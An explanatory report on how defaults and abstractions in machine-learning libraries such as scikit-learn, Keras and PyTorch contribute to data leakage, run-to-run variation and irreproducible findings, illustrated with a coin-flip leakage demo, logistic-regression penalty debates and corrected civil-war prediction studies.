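# How Defaults and Abstractions in Machine-Learning Frameworks Shape Common Research Errors

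## Defaults, abstractions and the research errors in question

Machine-learning frameworks are software libraries that supply standard code for preparing data, fitting a predictive model and measuring how well it predicts. Most researchers who use machine learning call functions from these libraries instead of writing the steps from scratch. They might use scikit-learn, a Python library for general statistical learning, or PyTorch and Keras for neural networks. Each call relies on choices that the library's developers made in advance, and one short call can run many operations that the researcher never looks at.

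That convenience is much of the reason physicians, biologists and political scientists can use the methods at all. It may also be one reason some of their results are wrong. How much do the tools' defaults and abstractions contribute to inflated scores, unreported variation between runs, benchmark scores from models whose training data included the answers, and findings that other groups cannot reproduce?

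### A good score on coin flips

A short program supplies most of the vocabulary. It condenses an example from the user guide of scikit-learn, with the import lines left out.

```python
rng = np.random.RandomState(42)
noise = rng.standard_normal((200, 10000))    # 200 rows, 10,000 features
flips = rng.choice(2, 200)                   # one random label per row

kept = SelectKBest(k=25).fit_transform(noise, flips)
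a, b, flips_a, flips_b = train_test_split(kept, flips, random_state=42)
model = HistGradientBoostingClassifier(random_state=1).fit(a, flips_a)
model.score(b, flips_b)                      # 0.76
```

The features are random numbers and the labels are coin flips, so no model can do better on new rows than chance accuracy, which is near 0.5 here. The program raises no error and reports an accuracy of 0.76, or 38 correct predictions on 50 test rows.

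Researchers divide their data because a model can fit its training rows almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. They use training data to set the model's parameters, validation data to choose between algorithms or settings during development, and test data once, at the end, to estimate how the finished model will perform on rows that played no part in making it. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) points out that the same library functions often score both validation and test data. Rows count as test data only if the researcher has not used them to fit the model or choose between versions.

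The program's error is to select features before splitting the data. `SelectKBest` scores each of the 10,000 columns by how strongly it is associated with the labels and keeps the best 25. In 200 rows of noise, the correlation between a column and the labels varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√200, or 0.07. Among 10,000 such columns, the top 25 will have correlations of roughly 0.2 or more, positive or negative, by chance alone. These correlations would disappear on new rows, but the 50 test rows were among the 200 used to choose the columns, so the correlations hold there too and inflate the model's test score.

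Preprocessing steps in scikit-learn have two main methods. `fit` computes something from the data, such as a column's average or the list of 25 columns to keep. `transform` applies that result to any rows the user passes in. `fit_transform` does both in one call. The sound order is to split the data first, call `fit` on the training rows only, and then call `transform` on both the training and test rows. In that order, accuracy on the coin flips falls to 0.5.

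A pipeline is an object that chains the preprocessing steps and the model. When the user calls `fit` on the pipeline with the training rows, every step computes its values from those rows only. This is especially useful in cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, because the pipeline repeats the feature selection in every round. On the same noise, the pipeline gives a mean accuracy of 0.43. The scikit-learn developers recommend pipelines for this reason, but using one is optional, and a pipeline offers no protection if the columns were selected before it receives them.

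### Defaults, abstractions and inherited settings

Complaints about a tool's "defaults" tend to run together three things with different remedies.

A default is the value or behaviour that a tool uses when the user specifies nothing. If a user passes only the data to scikit-learn's *train_test_split*, the function that divides the rows in the program above, it shuffles the rows without a fixed seed, puts a quarter of them in the test set, and does nothing to keep the classes in proportion. Shuffling suits unrelated rows. If the records are in time order, it puts some later records in the training data and some earlier ones in the test data, so the model predicts earlier records using information from later ones.

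An abstraction is an interface that lets a user run several steps without seeing them. In Keras, a single call to `fit` trains a network, and a user who adds `validation_split=0.2` also gets a score on a fifth of the data after each pass. The user sets the fraction but doesn't see how the rows are selected. According to Keras' *Model training APIs* documentation, they are the last rows in the order supplied, before any shuffling. The `shuffle` argument, on by default, applies only to the training rows. If a file lists ten equally large classes one after another, the validation set will therefore hold only the last two, and the training set will hold no example of either.

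An inherited setting is a choice written into tutorial, template or research code and copied into later projects. It may differ from the library's own default. For example, PyTorch's DataLoader, which feeds data to a model in batches, defaults to `drop_last=False`, which keeps the final, incomplete batch (*torch.utils.data*, 2025). In *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) found `drop_last=True`, which discards that batch, in the test loaders of several forecasting projects and traced it to the published code of an earlier model, Informer.

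The categories partly overlap. `train_test_split` has defaults, but it is also an abstraction because it wraps input checks, a shuffling splitter and the selection of rows into one line. In the coin-flip example, the user explicitly passed all 200 rows to `fit_transform`, so the misleading score does not strictly come from a default. The library contributed by combining computing a rule and applying it in one call, and by not checking where the rows came from. If the user had copied the two lines from a tutorial, the order of steps would also be an inherited choice.

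### Four kinds of leakage

The error in the program is an example of data leakage, which is building or choosing a model with information that would not be available when the model makes real predictions. Researchers have classified leakage in several ways. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) distinguishes eight types by what went wrong in the analysis. Yang and colleagues define three types that a program can detect by analyzing code. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) groups leaks by the statistical mechanism that inflates the score. Four kinds of leakage are enough to connect the three schemes.

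Preprocessing leakage comes from computing a transformation on training and test data together. Yang and colleagues separate operations that process each row separately, such as replacing a missing value with a fixed number, from operations that combine rows, such as replacing it with the column's average. Only operations that combine rows can carry information from test rows to training rows.

Preprocessing leakage covers two very different cases, scaling and feature selection. Scaling a column by its average and spread uses no labels. If the test rows are included, the average changes slightly, which shifts every row by the same small amount. A decision tree will give the same predictions with either average because it only compares values with thresholds. Feature selection usually does use the labels, including the test labels, and when there are thousands of columns, many can match those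 labels by chance. Roth compared leaky and clean versions of the same analyses and found that leaked scaling had a negligible effect, while leaked feature selection had a noticeable effect mainly when there were many columns relative to rows. A count of preprocessing leakage that combines the two cases is therefore a poor guide to how many results are wrong.

Overlap leakage occurs when training and test data share rows, or when one contains rows copied or synthesised from the other. Oversampling, which adds rows to rare classes by duplicating existing ones or generating similar ones, can easily cause it. If a researcher oversamples before splitting the data, the test set will contain copies or near-copies of training rows.

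Multi-test leakage occurs when a researcher repeatedly scores models on the same test data and chooses one by those scores. Suppose a researcher tries twenty models that all guess at random, independently, on 50 test rows. Each has an expected accuracy of 0.5, but the best of the twenty will typically score about 0.63. Reporting that score as a test result makes chance look like a finding, even though no line of the code is wrong.

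Split mismatch occurs when the division into training and test data does not match the intended use. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings (EEG) from 30 people. A random split of the segments puts parts of the same person's recording in both the training and test data. The score then measures how the model performs on people whose data was also used in training. For a claim about new patients, there are only 30 independent units, regardless of the number of segments. The same random split could be right for a device that will keep monitoring those 30 people. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise do not count dependence between training and test rows as leakage if the scientific claim concerns data with the same dependence. A library therefore cannot check whether a split is sound from the rows alone, because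 the answer depends on a purpose that someone has to specify.

| Kind of leakage | Kapoor and Narayanan | Yang and colleagues | Roth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Pre-processing on training and test set (L1.2); feature selection on both (L1.3) | Preprocessing leakage | Estimation leakage for scaling and similar steps; feature selection reported separately |
| Overlap | No test set (L1.1); duplicates (L1.4); oversampling before the split (part of L1.2) | Overlap leakage | Memorization leakage |
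| Multi-test | No separate type | Multi-test leakage | Selection leakage |
| Split mismatch | Temporal leakage (L3.1); nonindependence (L3.2); sampling bias (L3.3) | Out of scope | Boundary leakage |

The schemes correspond only roughly. Roth's memorization class also includes oversampling confined to the training rows, which is not leakage in the sense used here because it crosses no boundary. Roth's selection class includes using labels to encode categories as numbers, which Yang and colleagues' definition would place under preprocessing. Counts from studies that use different schemes therefore can't be compared without reclassifying some cases, and a survey built on Kapoor and Narayanan's types has no category for multi-test leakage.

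One of their types (L2) falls outside all four kinds. In this type, a model uses a feature that it should not have, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs when predicting high blood pressure. Yang and colleagues leave it out of scope because detecting it requires understanding what the columns mean. For the same reason, changes to general-purpose tools will probably help less with this type.

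### Seeds, nondeterminism and contamination

Fitting a model usually involves random numbers, which are used to shuffle rows, set a network's starting weights or pick subsets of features. A seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator and determines the sequence it produces. The program above sets three seeds, one each for the data, the split and the model. Without them, each run would have drawn new noise, a new split and possibly a different model. In scikit-learn, every `random_state` parameter defaults to `None`, so results vary between runs unless the user sets a seed. The variation itself is not an error, but it is an error to report a single run as if it were the only possible outcome, or to choose the seed with the best test score, which is multi-test leakage.

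Nondeterminism is the variation between runs that remains when code, data and seeds are the same. Part of it comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order may differ between runs. Another part comes from automatic tuning. An optional feature of cuDNN, the library behind many neural-network operations on Nvidia hardware, times several algorithms and keeps the fastest. Small variations in timing can change which algorithm it selects.

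Users can reduce this variation by turning on a setting that is off by default and separate from the seed. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), this setting makes the library use deterministic algorithms where they exist and raise an error for operations known to have none. These algorithms are often slower, and identical results are not guaranteed across releases or platforms even with the setting on. Fixing the seed therefore controls only one of several sources of variation.

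Contamination occurs when a model has access to test questions or answers, either in training or during the test. The term is used mainly in evaluating language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Training text from the web may include the questions, and a model with a search tool may find the answers during the test. Contamination in training resembles overlap leakage, except that the researcher running the benchmark often did not assemble the training data and cannot inspect it.

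### Rerunning, repeating and being right

*Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Coakley and colleagues, 2023) compares several meanings of "reproducible", and the official ones conflict. The US National Academies define reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. The Association for Computing Machinery defines it as a different team obtaining the main results, partly using the original authors' materials. To avoid this conflict, this report uses three plainer terms. A rerun executes the same code on the same data. An independent repeat is a new attempt by other people, who may write their own code or collect their own data. A valid conclusion is one that the evidence supports.

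Gundersen and colleagues distinguish degrees of reproducibility, which they illustrate by comparing two image classifiers. If a second team's model gives every test image the same label as the original did, the outcome is reproducible. If some labels differ but the same analysis still favours the same classifier, the analysis is reproducible. If the second team uses a different performance measure but reaches the same conclusion, the interpretation is reproducible. Setting a seed helps most with reproducing the outcome, the narrowest degree, and Gundersen and colleagues note that getting the same outcome in every run does not make a finding robust.

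The coin-flip program shows how much the senses can differ. Anyone with the same software can run it again and get 0.76, and someone who rewrites it in another language with the steps in the same order will get a similarly inflated score. In both cases, the conclusion that the features predict the labels is false. For this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct, a stricter standard than their "computational reproducibility". Baygin and colleagues make the corresponding point that repeated cross-validation doesn't fix a wrong split, because averaging over more splits only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more stable.

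### When is the tool a cause?

Almost every mistake in applied machine learning occurs in code that uses some library, so a library's use in faulty code is weak evidence that the library caused the mistake. The useful test is whether fewer errors would occur if the library changed while its users, their task and their incentives stayed the same.

Each of those conditions rules out a rival explanation. Beginners may prefer the simplest tools, so a high error rate among a tool's users could reflect their inexperience. Some tasks, such as prediction from a few hundred patients and thousands of genes, are prone to leakage in any software. And a researcher under pressure to report a high score has less reason to investigate a suspicious 0.76 than a suspicious 0.43. A tool can still pass the test without being the only cause. Gundersen and colleagues observe that researchers make some design decisions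 actively and others passively, and a default can affect the passive ones even if every user is free to override it.

The test's result differs across the examples above. If scikit-learn's developers turned off shuffling in `train_test_split`, some users with time-ordered data would get a better split. Others, whose files list one class after another, would get a test set full of classes missing from training, as can already happen with the Keras rule. A fair count has to include the errors that the change would add. Changing PyTorch's default would not help the forecasting projects, because the default already keeps the last batch, so only a change to the copied code would help.

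There are also two causal links to establish, and they need different evidence. The first is that an error produces a wrong score. A computer can test this by running the same analysis with and without the error, as in Roth's experiments, which analyse the same data twice with the same folds and seed and vary only the leak. The second is that a tool leads researchers to make the error. Nobody can watch the same researcher approach the same problem afresh with two different tools. The closest substitute would be to randomly assign tools to comparable people. The next best would be to count errors before and after a default changed within one library, provided that the users and their work did not change at the same time.

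## Why a default could cause an error

Behavioural scientists have randomly assigned people to different defaults and shown how much a preset answer can influence people's choices, even when they are free to change it. The participants were people such as potential organ donors, not programmers.

### Experiments on preset answers

Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would donate their organs and varied the preset answer. The share who agreed was 42% when the preset answer was "no", 82% when it was "yes", and 79% when there was no preset answer. Compared with having no preset, presetting "yes" therefore made almost no difference, while presetting "no" lowered the share by 37 percentage points.

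Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found that effective consent ranged from 4% to 28% where citizens had to opt in, and from 86% to nearly 100% where they had to opt out. But these countries differ in more than their defaults, and consent does not always lead to a transplant. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review, concluded that presumed consent is only one of many factors behind the number of organs donated. Similarly, a software default could change a setting in thousands of programs but alter few research conclusions.

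*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, a default shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). With an effect of that size, making one of two options the default could raise its share from about 37% to about 63%.

The effects behind this average vary widely. White and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Limits of Defaults* that the meta-analysis had an I² of 98%, meaning that nearly all the variation between studies came from real differences in the effect, not from sampling noise. Many of the studies found no effect or a negative one. The interval of 0.53 to 0.83 is for the average effect, so it is a poor forecast for any particular default.

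The average may also be too high, because journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, PNAS, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which change how people see their options without removing any, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, PNAS, 2022) reanalysed the data and found an effect of 0.04. Defaults were only one kind of nudge in those data, so the reanalysis doesn't show that defaults have no effect, but it is a good reason not to apply the figure of 0.68 to software.

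### From donors to programmers

According to an article from Columbia Business School, Johnson's explanations for why people keep a default include that changing it takes effort and that people may read it as a recommendation. Both could apply to a software library, because looking up an argument takes time and most users assume, often correctly, that the developers know more about numerical methods.

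Programmers seem to leave many settings at their defaults. *Improving the Learnability of Machine Learning APIs by Semi-Automated API Wrapping* (Reimann and Kniesel-Wünsche, 2022) examined 41,867 programs that used scikit-learn, collected from Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction competitions. Across the collection, 57% of the library's public parameters never took more than one value. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the count includes parameters of functions that nobody called and settings that few people have reason to change, such as whether a model copies its input. It also gives a parameter that only one program changed the same weight as one that everybody tunes.

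The donor sees a question with an answer already marked, whereas a programmer who types `LogisticRegression()` sees no question. That could make programmers more likely to keep a default than the people in the experiments were. On the other hand, programmers can rerun the code with another value and compare the scores.

*In the Literature* (2005) quotes Johnson and Goldstein's remark that defaults should have little or no effect on people with strong preferences. Researchers usually strongly prefer a high score but have no view about most of the settings behind it. If so, they will find and change defaults that visibly lower the score, and keep those that raise it or don't affect it.

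Finally, many research errors don't involve a default. In the coin-flip program, no argument controlled whether feature selection came before the split. The experiments on defaults therefore apply mainly to the first of the four mechanisms below, the silent choice. The other three concern abstractions and copied code.

### A choice the user never learns of

Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. In its ordinary form, fitting means finding the weights, or coefficients, that make the observed outcomes most probable. scikit-learn's version adds a penalty unless the user turns it off. It minimises

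total prediction loss + (sum of squared coefficients) / 2C

with C = 1 by default. The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. Mathematically, it is equivalent to assuming in advance that each coefficient comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

In June 2019 Eric Van der Velden, who was learning scikit-learn from a textbook, wrote to its mailing list about a model that identifies one species of iris from petal width. The library gave a coefficient of 2.62 per centimetre, while two methods he had programmed himself both gave 12.95. He worked out that scikit-learn's default regularization penalty explained the difference and asked why it was always applied. Andreas Mueller (2019), in the thread *LogisticRegression*, replied for the maintainers that users could now switch the penalty off and that he had opened an issue about improving the documentation.

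The two models classify all 150 flowers identically, because both switch from "no" to "yes" just above 1.6 cm and the widths are recorded only to the nearest millimetre. But their probabilities differ. For a petal 2 cm wide, the penalised model gives 0.73 and the unpenalised one 0.99. A researcher who checks only accuracy would miss this difference. Anyone who reports the penalised coefficient as the strength of an association would give a fifth of the figure from ordinary logistic regression.

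The effect of C = 1 also depends on a dataset's units and size. If Van der Velden had measured petals in millimetres, the same relationship would have needed a coefficient a tenth as large, and the penalty on it would have been a hundredth as large. More rows add to the total loss but not to the penalty, so the default matters less in large samples. When a user raised this in *Difference in normalization between Lasso and LogisticRegression + L1* (2019), someone replied that the default would be dangerous to change. The iris result was also affected by a second default, the solver. At the time this was liblinear, which also penalises the model's constant term, a behaviour described as "bad" in scikit-learn's user guide, *Linear Models*. Version 0.22 replaced liblinear as the default, so the same code gives different numbers today.

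Users had been objecting to the penalty for some time. In a GitHub request titled *Suggestion: Add support for unpenalized logistic regression*, one wrote that people coming from the statistical language R found it very surprising. Someone replied that interpreting coefficients was a matter for statistical analysis, which was not really the library's focus. In August 2019 a blogger signing as W. D. published *Scikit-learn's Defaults are Wrong*. The consultancy Xebia summarised the post as arguing that the penalty can make a model learn less than it could from the data, and that a fixed value of 1 hides the need to tune that value.

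The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the post on his own blog, in *The default prior for logistic regression coefficients in Scikit-learn* (2019). He agreed that users should put features on a common scale first and that defaults should be as clear as possible, but he defended having a penalty. Without one, the coefficient of a feature that perfectly separates the two outcomes grows towards infinity. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland replied that a strong default penalty can do harm in studies of causes. Epidemiologists include age and sex in a model to remove their influence from the effect of interest, and shrinking those coefficients leaves some of that influence in. He also expected users to defend such results by saying they had followed an accepted default.

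One commenter wanted the function to raise an error unless the user supplied a value. He accepted defaults for how to compute an answer, where developers usually know more than users, but not for which question to answer. His proposal would put users in a similar position to Johnson and Goldstein's group with no preset answer, though a programmer might copy the required value from a tutorial.

According to the user guide, the penalty is on by default because it is common in machine learning, though not in statistics, and because it improves numerical stability. *API design for machine learning software* (Buitinck, Louppe and colleagues, 2013), in which the library's developers set out its design principles, makes a broader case for "sensible defaults". Whenever an operation needs a parameter, the library should supply a value that gives a reasonable baseline, so that models work as well as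 possible "out-of-box for non-experts". This also lets users replace one algorithm with another by changing a single name. No default is neutral here, because turning the penalty off is also a modelling choice. scikit-learn's `LinearRegression` has no penalty, and in a 2020 mailing-list thread about code on GitHub, the maintainer Gaël Varoquaux said it frightened him a little that so many people used it.

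scikit-learn still applies the penalty by default. The *LogisticRegression* documentation now states this near the top, and the development version renames the setting from C to alpha but keeps the default value of 1.

If unnoticed defaults cause errors, researchers should make fewer errors once they know about the setting, even if they learn nothing else. Errors should also be most common where a setting changes the conclusion but hardly affects the score, as the penalty does with the iris data. And researchers who believe they ran the same method in two libraries should get different answers.

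### Values that persist between calls

In scikit-learn, the object that a user fits also makes predictions, and `fit` stores the results of training inside it. Buitinck and colleagues considered using separate objects for fitting and prediction, but decided that a linked pair would confuse newcomers and add maintenance work.

Their own example of scaling shows how stored values can go wrong.

```python
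scaler.fit(X_train)
X_train = scaler.transform(X_train)
```

The first time this code runs, it computes each column's mean and spread from the training rows and puts those rows on a standard scale. If a researcher runs it a second time in a notebook, where code runs in separate cells, it fits the scaler to rows that already have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. Those values replace the original mean and spread stored in the scaler, so `scaler.transform(X_test)` later returns the test rows unchanged. The model has trained on scaled data but now receives raw data, and no error message appears.

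Buitinck and colleagues made the stored values public attributes, so anyone who printed them would see the zeros and ones, but nothing prompts the user to look.

Errors of this kind depend on the order in which someone ran the code, so they should be more common in notebooks than in scripts that run from top to bottom. Restarting and running everything once should make them disappear. The coin-flip error would remain after a restart, so restarting is a practical way to tell the two apart.

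### Arrays that carry no record of their role

Buitinck and colleagues also chose to represent datasets as plain NumPy arrays, which are grids of numbers. They contrast these arrays with the more elaborate data objects in Weka, an older toolkit. Arrays are fast, and most scientists who use Python already know them.

In scikit-learn, training and test rows are held in arrays of the same type, so `fit` and `score` accept either, any number of times. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) gives a short program that trains two models, scores both on the test set and prints the results for the researcher to pick the better one. Choosing a model this way is multi-test leakage, and nothing in scikit-learn prevents it. Roth argues that the problem is a lack of enforcement rather than knowledge, since textbooks have taught the correct rule for over a decade.

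The library's options are also mostly strings and numbers, reflecting the same preference for simple types. Reimann and Kniesel-Wünsche found that a misspelt option for a decision tree, "giny" for "gini", was accepted at first but crashed the program when fitting began, wasting a few minutes. They also found that users could request a linear support vector machine and set the degree of a polynomial. The degree has no effect, and the library gives no warning, so the setting can end up in a paper.

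The use of plain arrays better explains why a mistake goes unnoticed than why someone makes it. If plain arrays do contribute to mistakes, even experts should sometimes mix up training and test data, and a tool that labels rows and checks the labels should reduce such mistakes without extra teaching. Roth has built such a tool but leaves testing its effect on human-written code to a future experiment.

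### The shortest path and its copies

Some mistakes take less typing than the correct version. Calling `fit_transform` on the whole dataset takes one line, while splitting the data first and fitting only on the training set takes several. Roth's program is also shorter than the correct version, which needs a separate validation set. Roth writes that "the leaky path is the short path" and argues that language models reproduce it when they write code, because most of the examples they learned from score models on the test set. He doesn't measure how often they do this.

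Convenience can also lead researchers to make more attempts. Buitinck and colleagues rightly present easy swapping of algorithms as a strength, but it also lets a researcher try twenty models on the same test rows with little effort.

Tutorials can spread the habit of relying on defaults. W. D. complained that a logistic regression tutorial never tuned the penalty, so readers would not learn that it needed tuning. But examples can also teach sound habits. In their paper, Buitinck and colleagues fit the scaler only on training rows and tune a model by cross-validation within the training set.

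If copying is the cause, code with the error should resemble the examples people learned from, down to variable names and odd settings. The errors should also persist after the library changes, as long as the old examples still circulate. Rewriting a popular tutorial should then reduce errors in new code even if the library stays the same.

### Errors that the tools prevent

Abstractions can also prevent errors by handling steps that researchers would otherwise have to code themselves. Suppose a researcher compares 20 settings using ten-fold cross-validation. That takes 200 fits, each with its own scaling and feature selection. In scikit-learn, the researcher can pass a pipeline to `GridSearchCV`, which handles all 200. Someone writing the loops by hand has to keep the training and held-out rows separate in every fit, and few colleagues will ever read that code.

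Hand-written code has no maintainers or test suite unless its author supplies them. Van der Velden's careful check on the iris model revealed the penalty, but one of the two functions he posted uses a variable, `t`, that his message never defines. The variable presumably existed in his session, but the code would fail for anyone who copied it into a new one. A single example can't show how common such slips are, but it does show that hand-written code can have errors too, which makes it a poor baseline for judging a library's error rate.

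Other causes could produce the same failures with any software. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock et al., 2024) attributes much of the problem to a lack of training and to a research culture in which careers depend on publishing often and careful, open work earns little reward. A researcher can pick out the best of 20 scores by hand, and writing everything from scratch won't prevent leakage if the researcher has never heard of it.

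These explanations lead to different predictions. Pressure to publish should favour mistakes that raise scores. Confusing tools should produce both mistakes that raise scores and mistakes that lower them. Running the scaling cell twice, for example, will usually make the model perform badly. Early drafts of code would be better evidence than published papers, because researchers tend to find and fix mistakes that hurt their results before they submit. If poor training is the main cause, experts should make far fewer errors than beginners using the same library.

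### Easy tools and non-experts

Some researchers blame ease of use itself. Semmelrock, Kopeinik and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research*, attribute widespread leakage to the growing number of non-experts who use machine learning, and say that automated libraries and no-code tools increase that number. The 2024 paper repeats the claim and extends it to machine-learning libraries in general. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, write more cautiously that the availability of such tools "may be" one reason for a "push the button" approach.

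The evidence behind this is thin. Both Semmelrock papers cite only a 2022 news article in *Nature* for the growing number of non-experts. Apicella and colleagues note that 11 of the 17 fields in which Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage are not directly related to computer science. But that list only includes fields where someone looked for leakage and found it, and it gives no error rate for experts or non-experts. The other six fields suggest that computer scientists leak data too. Apicella and colleagues' own experiments use synthetic data to show how leakage affects a score, and they don't test who causes it.

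The first half of the claim is plausible. Buitinck and colleagues wanted scikit-learn to be accessible to people who are not machine-learning experts, and its popularity suggests that they succeeded. None of these papers makes the comparison needed to support the second half, that newcomers leak more often than experts doing similar work. Semmelrock and colleagues note that automated tools can standardise workflows by default, which might protect beginners from some mistakes even if it leaves others, such as unrepresentative data, for an expert to spot.

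Even if the claim is true, it describes a different kind of cause from the four mechanisms. An easy tool could increase the number of flawed papers by changing who does the analysis, without making any individual more likely to err. An experiment that gave two tools to comparable people would not detect this effect. The remedy would also differ, because making the library harder to use would keep out careful newcomers along with careless ones.

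## Surveys of published papers

Researchers in at least 30 fields have found data leakage in published papers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. Their online list had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 affected papers by its last update in May 2024.

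These counts show that leakage is widespread, but they provide much less evidence about whether tools cause it, because reviewers rarely noted which library or function an author had used.

### What the count of 648 papers means

Fields have different names for the same mistakes, so Kapoor and Narayanan could not search for reviews systematically. They collected the ones they could find and call the total a lower bound. Most reviewers read only the papers, but many errors are visible only in the code. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) measured how much access to code and logs helps language models audit papers written by automated research systems. The models detected four pitfalls, including leakage, much more accurately when given the code and logs than when given only the paper.

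The total of 648 affected papers doesn't measure how common leakage is. Only 20 of the 41 rows give the number of papers examined, and in those the affected share ranges from 15% (18 of 122 neuroimaging papers) to 100% (all 17 papers on satellite imaging). Seven of the other rows each cover a single paper. Reviewers probably also choose literatures they already find suspicious. One review of legal prediction accounts for almost a quarter of the total, with 156 affected papers out of 171.

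The count also depends on which papers it includes. In their 2022 preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 329 papers, including all 62 from a radiology review and all 30 from a computer-security review. The running list counts only 16 and 22 of these. The old total is still cited, for example in *scicode-lint* (2026), which also cites van de Mortel and van Wingen's finding that 45% of the MRI studies in a meta-analysis had procedures consistent with leakage. Such procedures are weaker evidence than a leak confirmed in the code.

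### Errors that a library could detect

The running list includes the pitfalls reported in each review. A library could in principle detect some of these pitfalls, such as scoring a model on its training rows, from the operations alone. Others depend on facts that the data array doesn't contain, such as which rows come from the same patient.

| Pitfalls named in the review | Reviews | Affected papers | Example |
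|---|---|---|---|
| Only errors visible in the operations or rows: no separate test set, preprocessing or feature selection on all rows, duplicates | 19 | 244 | Clinical epidemiology: feature selection on training and test data in 48 of 71 papers |
| Only errors that require knowledge of the data: related rows, time order, illegitimate features, unrepresentative test data | 14 | 283 | Software engineering: temporal leakage in 11 of 58 papers |
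| Both | 8 | 121 | Radiology: five pitfalls across 39 of 50 papers |

The legal review accounts for 156 of the 283 papers in the second row, so the balance between the two groups depends heavily on one source. The pitfalls it reports are illegitimate features, temporal leakage and related cases. If a model predicts a verdict from a text that the court wrote after deciding, no check on an array of word counts will reveal the problem. Tools can still help with some errors of this kind. For example, scikit-learn has splitters that keep all of a patient's rows on the same side of the split, but the user has to supply the column that identifies the patients.

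Better tools would not have prevented every error, even in the first row. A library can find identical rows in a dataset, but it may miss that two slightly different photographs show the same skin lesion. Some of the errors also predate today's tools. The earliest review covers 15 papers on family relations, none of which had a separate test set. It dates from 2001, years before the first release of scikit-learn.

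### How complex models lost their lead in civil-war prediction

In political science, Kapoor and Narayanan did more than most reviewers by rerunning the analyses themselves. Their search for work on civil-war prediction returned 124 papers. Fifteen of these predicted civil war and used a training and test split, and 12 of the 15 shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 had leakage. These four were also the only ones of the 12 to claim that complex models, such as random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees), outperformed logistic regression.

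Three of the four studies measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) tested their random forest on records in which over 95% of the values were missing. Seventy of the 90 variables had no values at all. They filled the gaps by running `rfImpute`, an R function, on the training and test rows together, including each row's outcome (whether a war had begun). The function therefore filled in the test rows using patterns from the training rows and the test rows' own outcomes.

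Agricultural exports as a share of GDP show the effect clearly. In the original data, the values for war and peace overlapped considerably. Among the values that `rfImpute` filled in, they separated completely, with the peace cases concentrated in a narrow range. The leak helped the random forest more than logistic regression, because a random forest can learn such a range, while logistic regression can only learn that the risk rises or falls steadily with the variable.

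Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the mechanism with simulated data. They generated 2,000 cases, half war and half peace, with a single feature that was on average one standard deviation higher in the war cases. No rule based on this feature can be right more than about 69% of the time. They then deleted up to 95% of the feature's values, filled them in by the same method and scored a random forest on half of the cases. The measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values, even though losing information should make predictions worse.

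Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused the completed dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had released, rather than filling in missing data themselves. The leak was therefore already in the file when they divided its rows into training and test sets. Wang's paper was a published critique of Muchlinski's, but neither Wang nor a second pair of critics noticed the problem, and it remained in the code after Muchlinski's team revised it in response.

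Kaufman and colleagues (2019) made a different mistake by including features that directly recorded the start of a war or the number of wars in progress, so the model's inputs contained the answer. They also made errors that lowered scores, such as tuning one model, the lasso, so badly that it always predicted peace.

| Study | Measure | Best complex model, reported → corrected | Best logistic regression, reported → corrected |
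|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 0.94 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Wang | AUC | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.990 → 0.974 | 0.987 → 0.972 |

After correction, complex models still outperformed logistic regression by 0.01 in Wang's data and 0.002 in Kaufman's, but did worse than it in the other two. In Kaufman's data, predicting that each country would repeat the previous year's outcome gave an accuracy of 0.975, higher than either type of model. Wang's cross-validation also mixed earlier and later years. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained on the years before 1988 and tested on later ones, logistic regression scored 0.80 and the complex models 0.77.

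The corrected scores may still be somewhat too high. Kapoor and Narayanan ran `rfImpute` separately on the training and test rows for Colaresi and Mahmood's data and for Wang's. The function needs an outcome for every row, so if they gave it the real test outcomes, some information still leaked. Their own reason for calling these results a possible upper bound is that a model making one prediction at a time would not have a whole batch of test rows to learn from.

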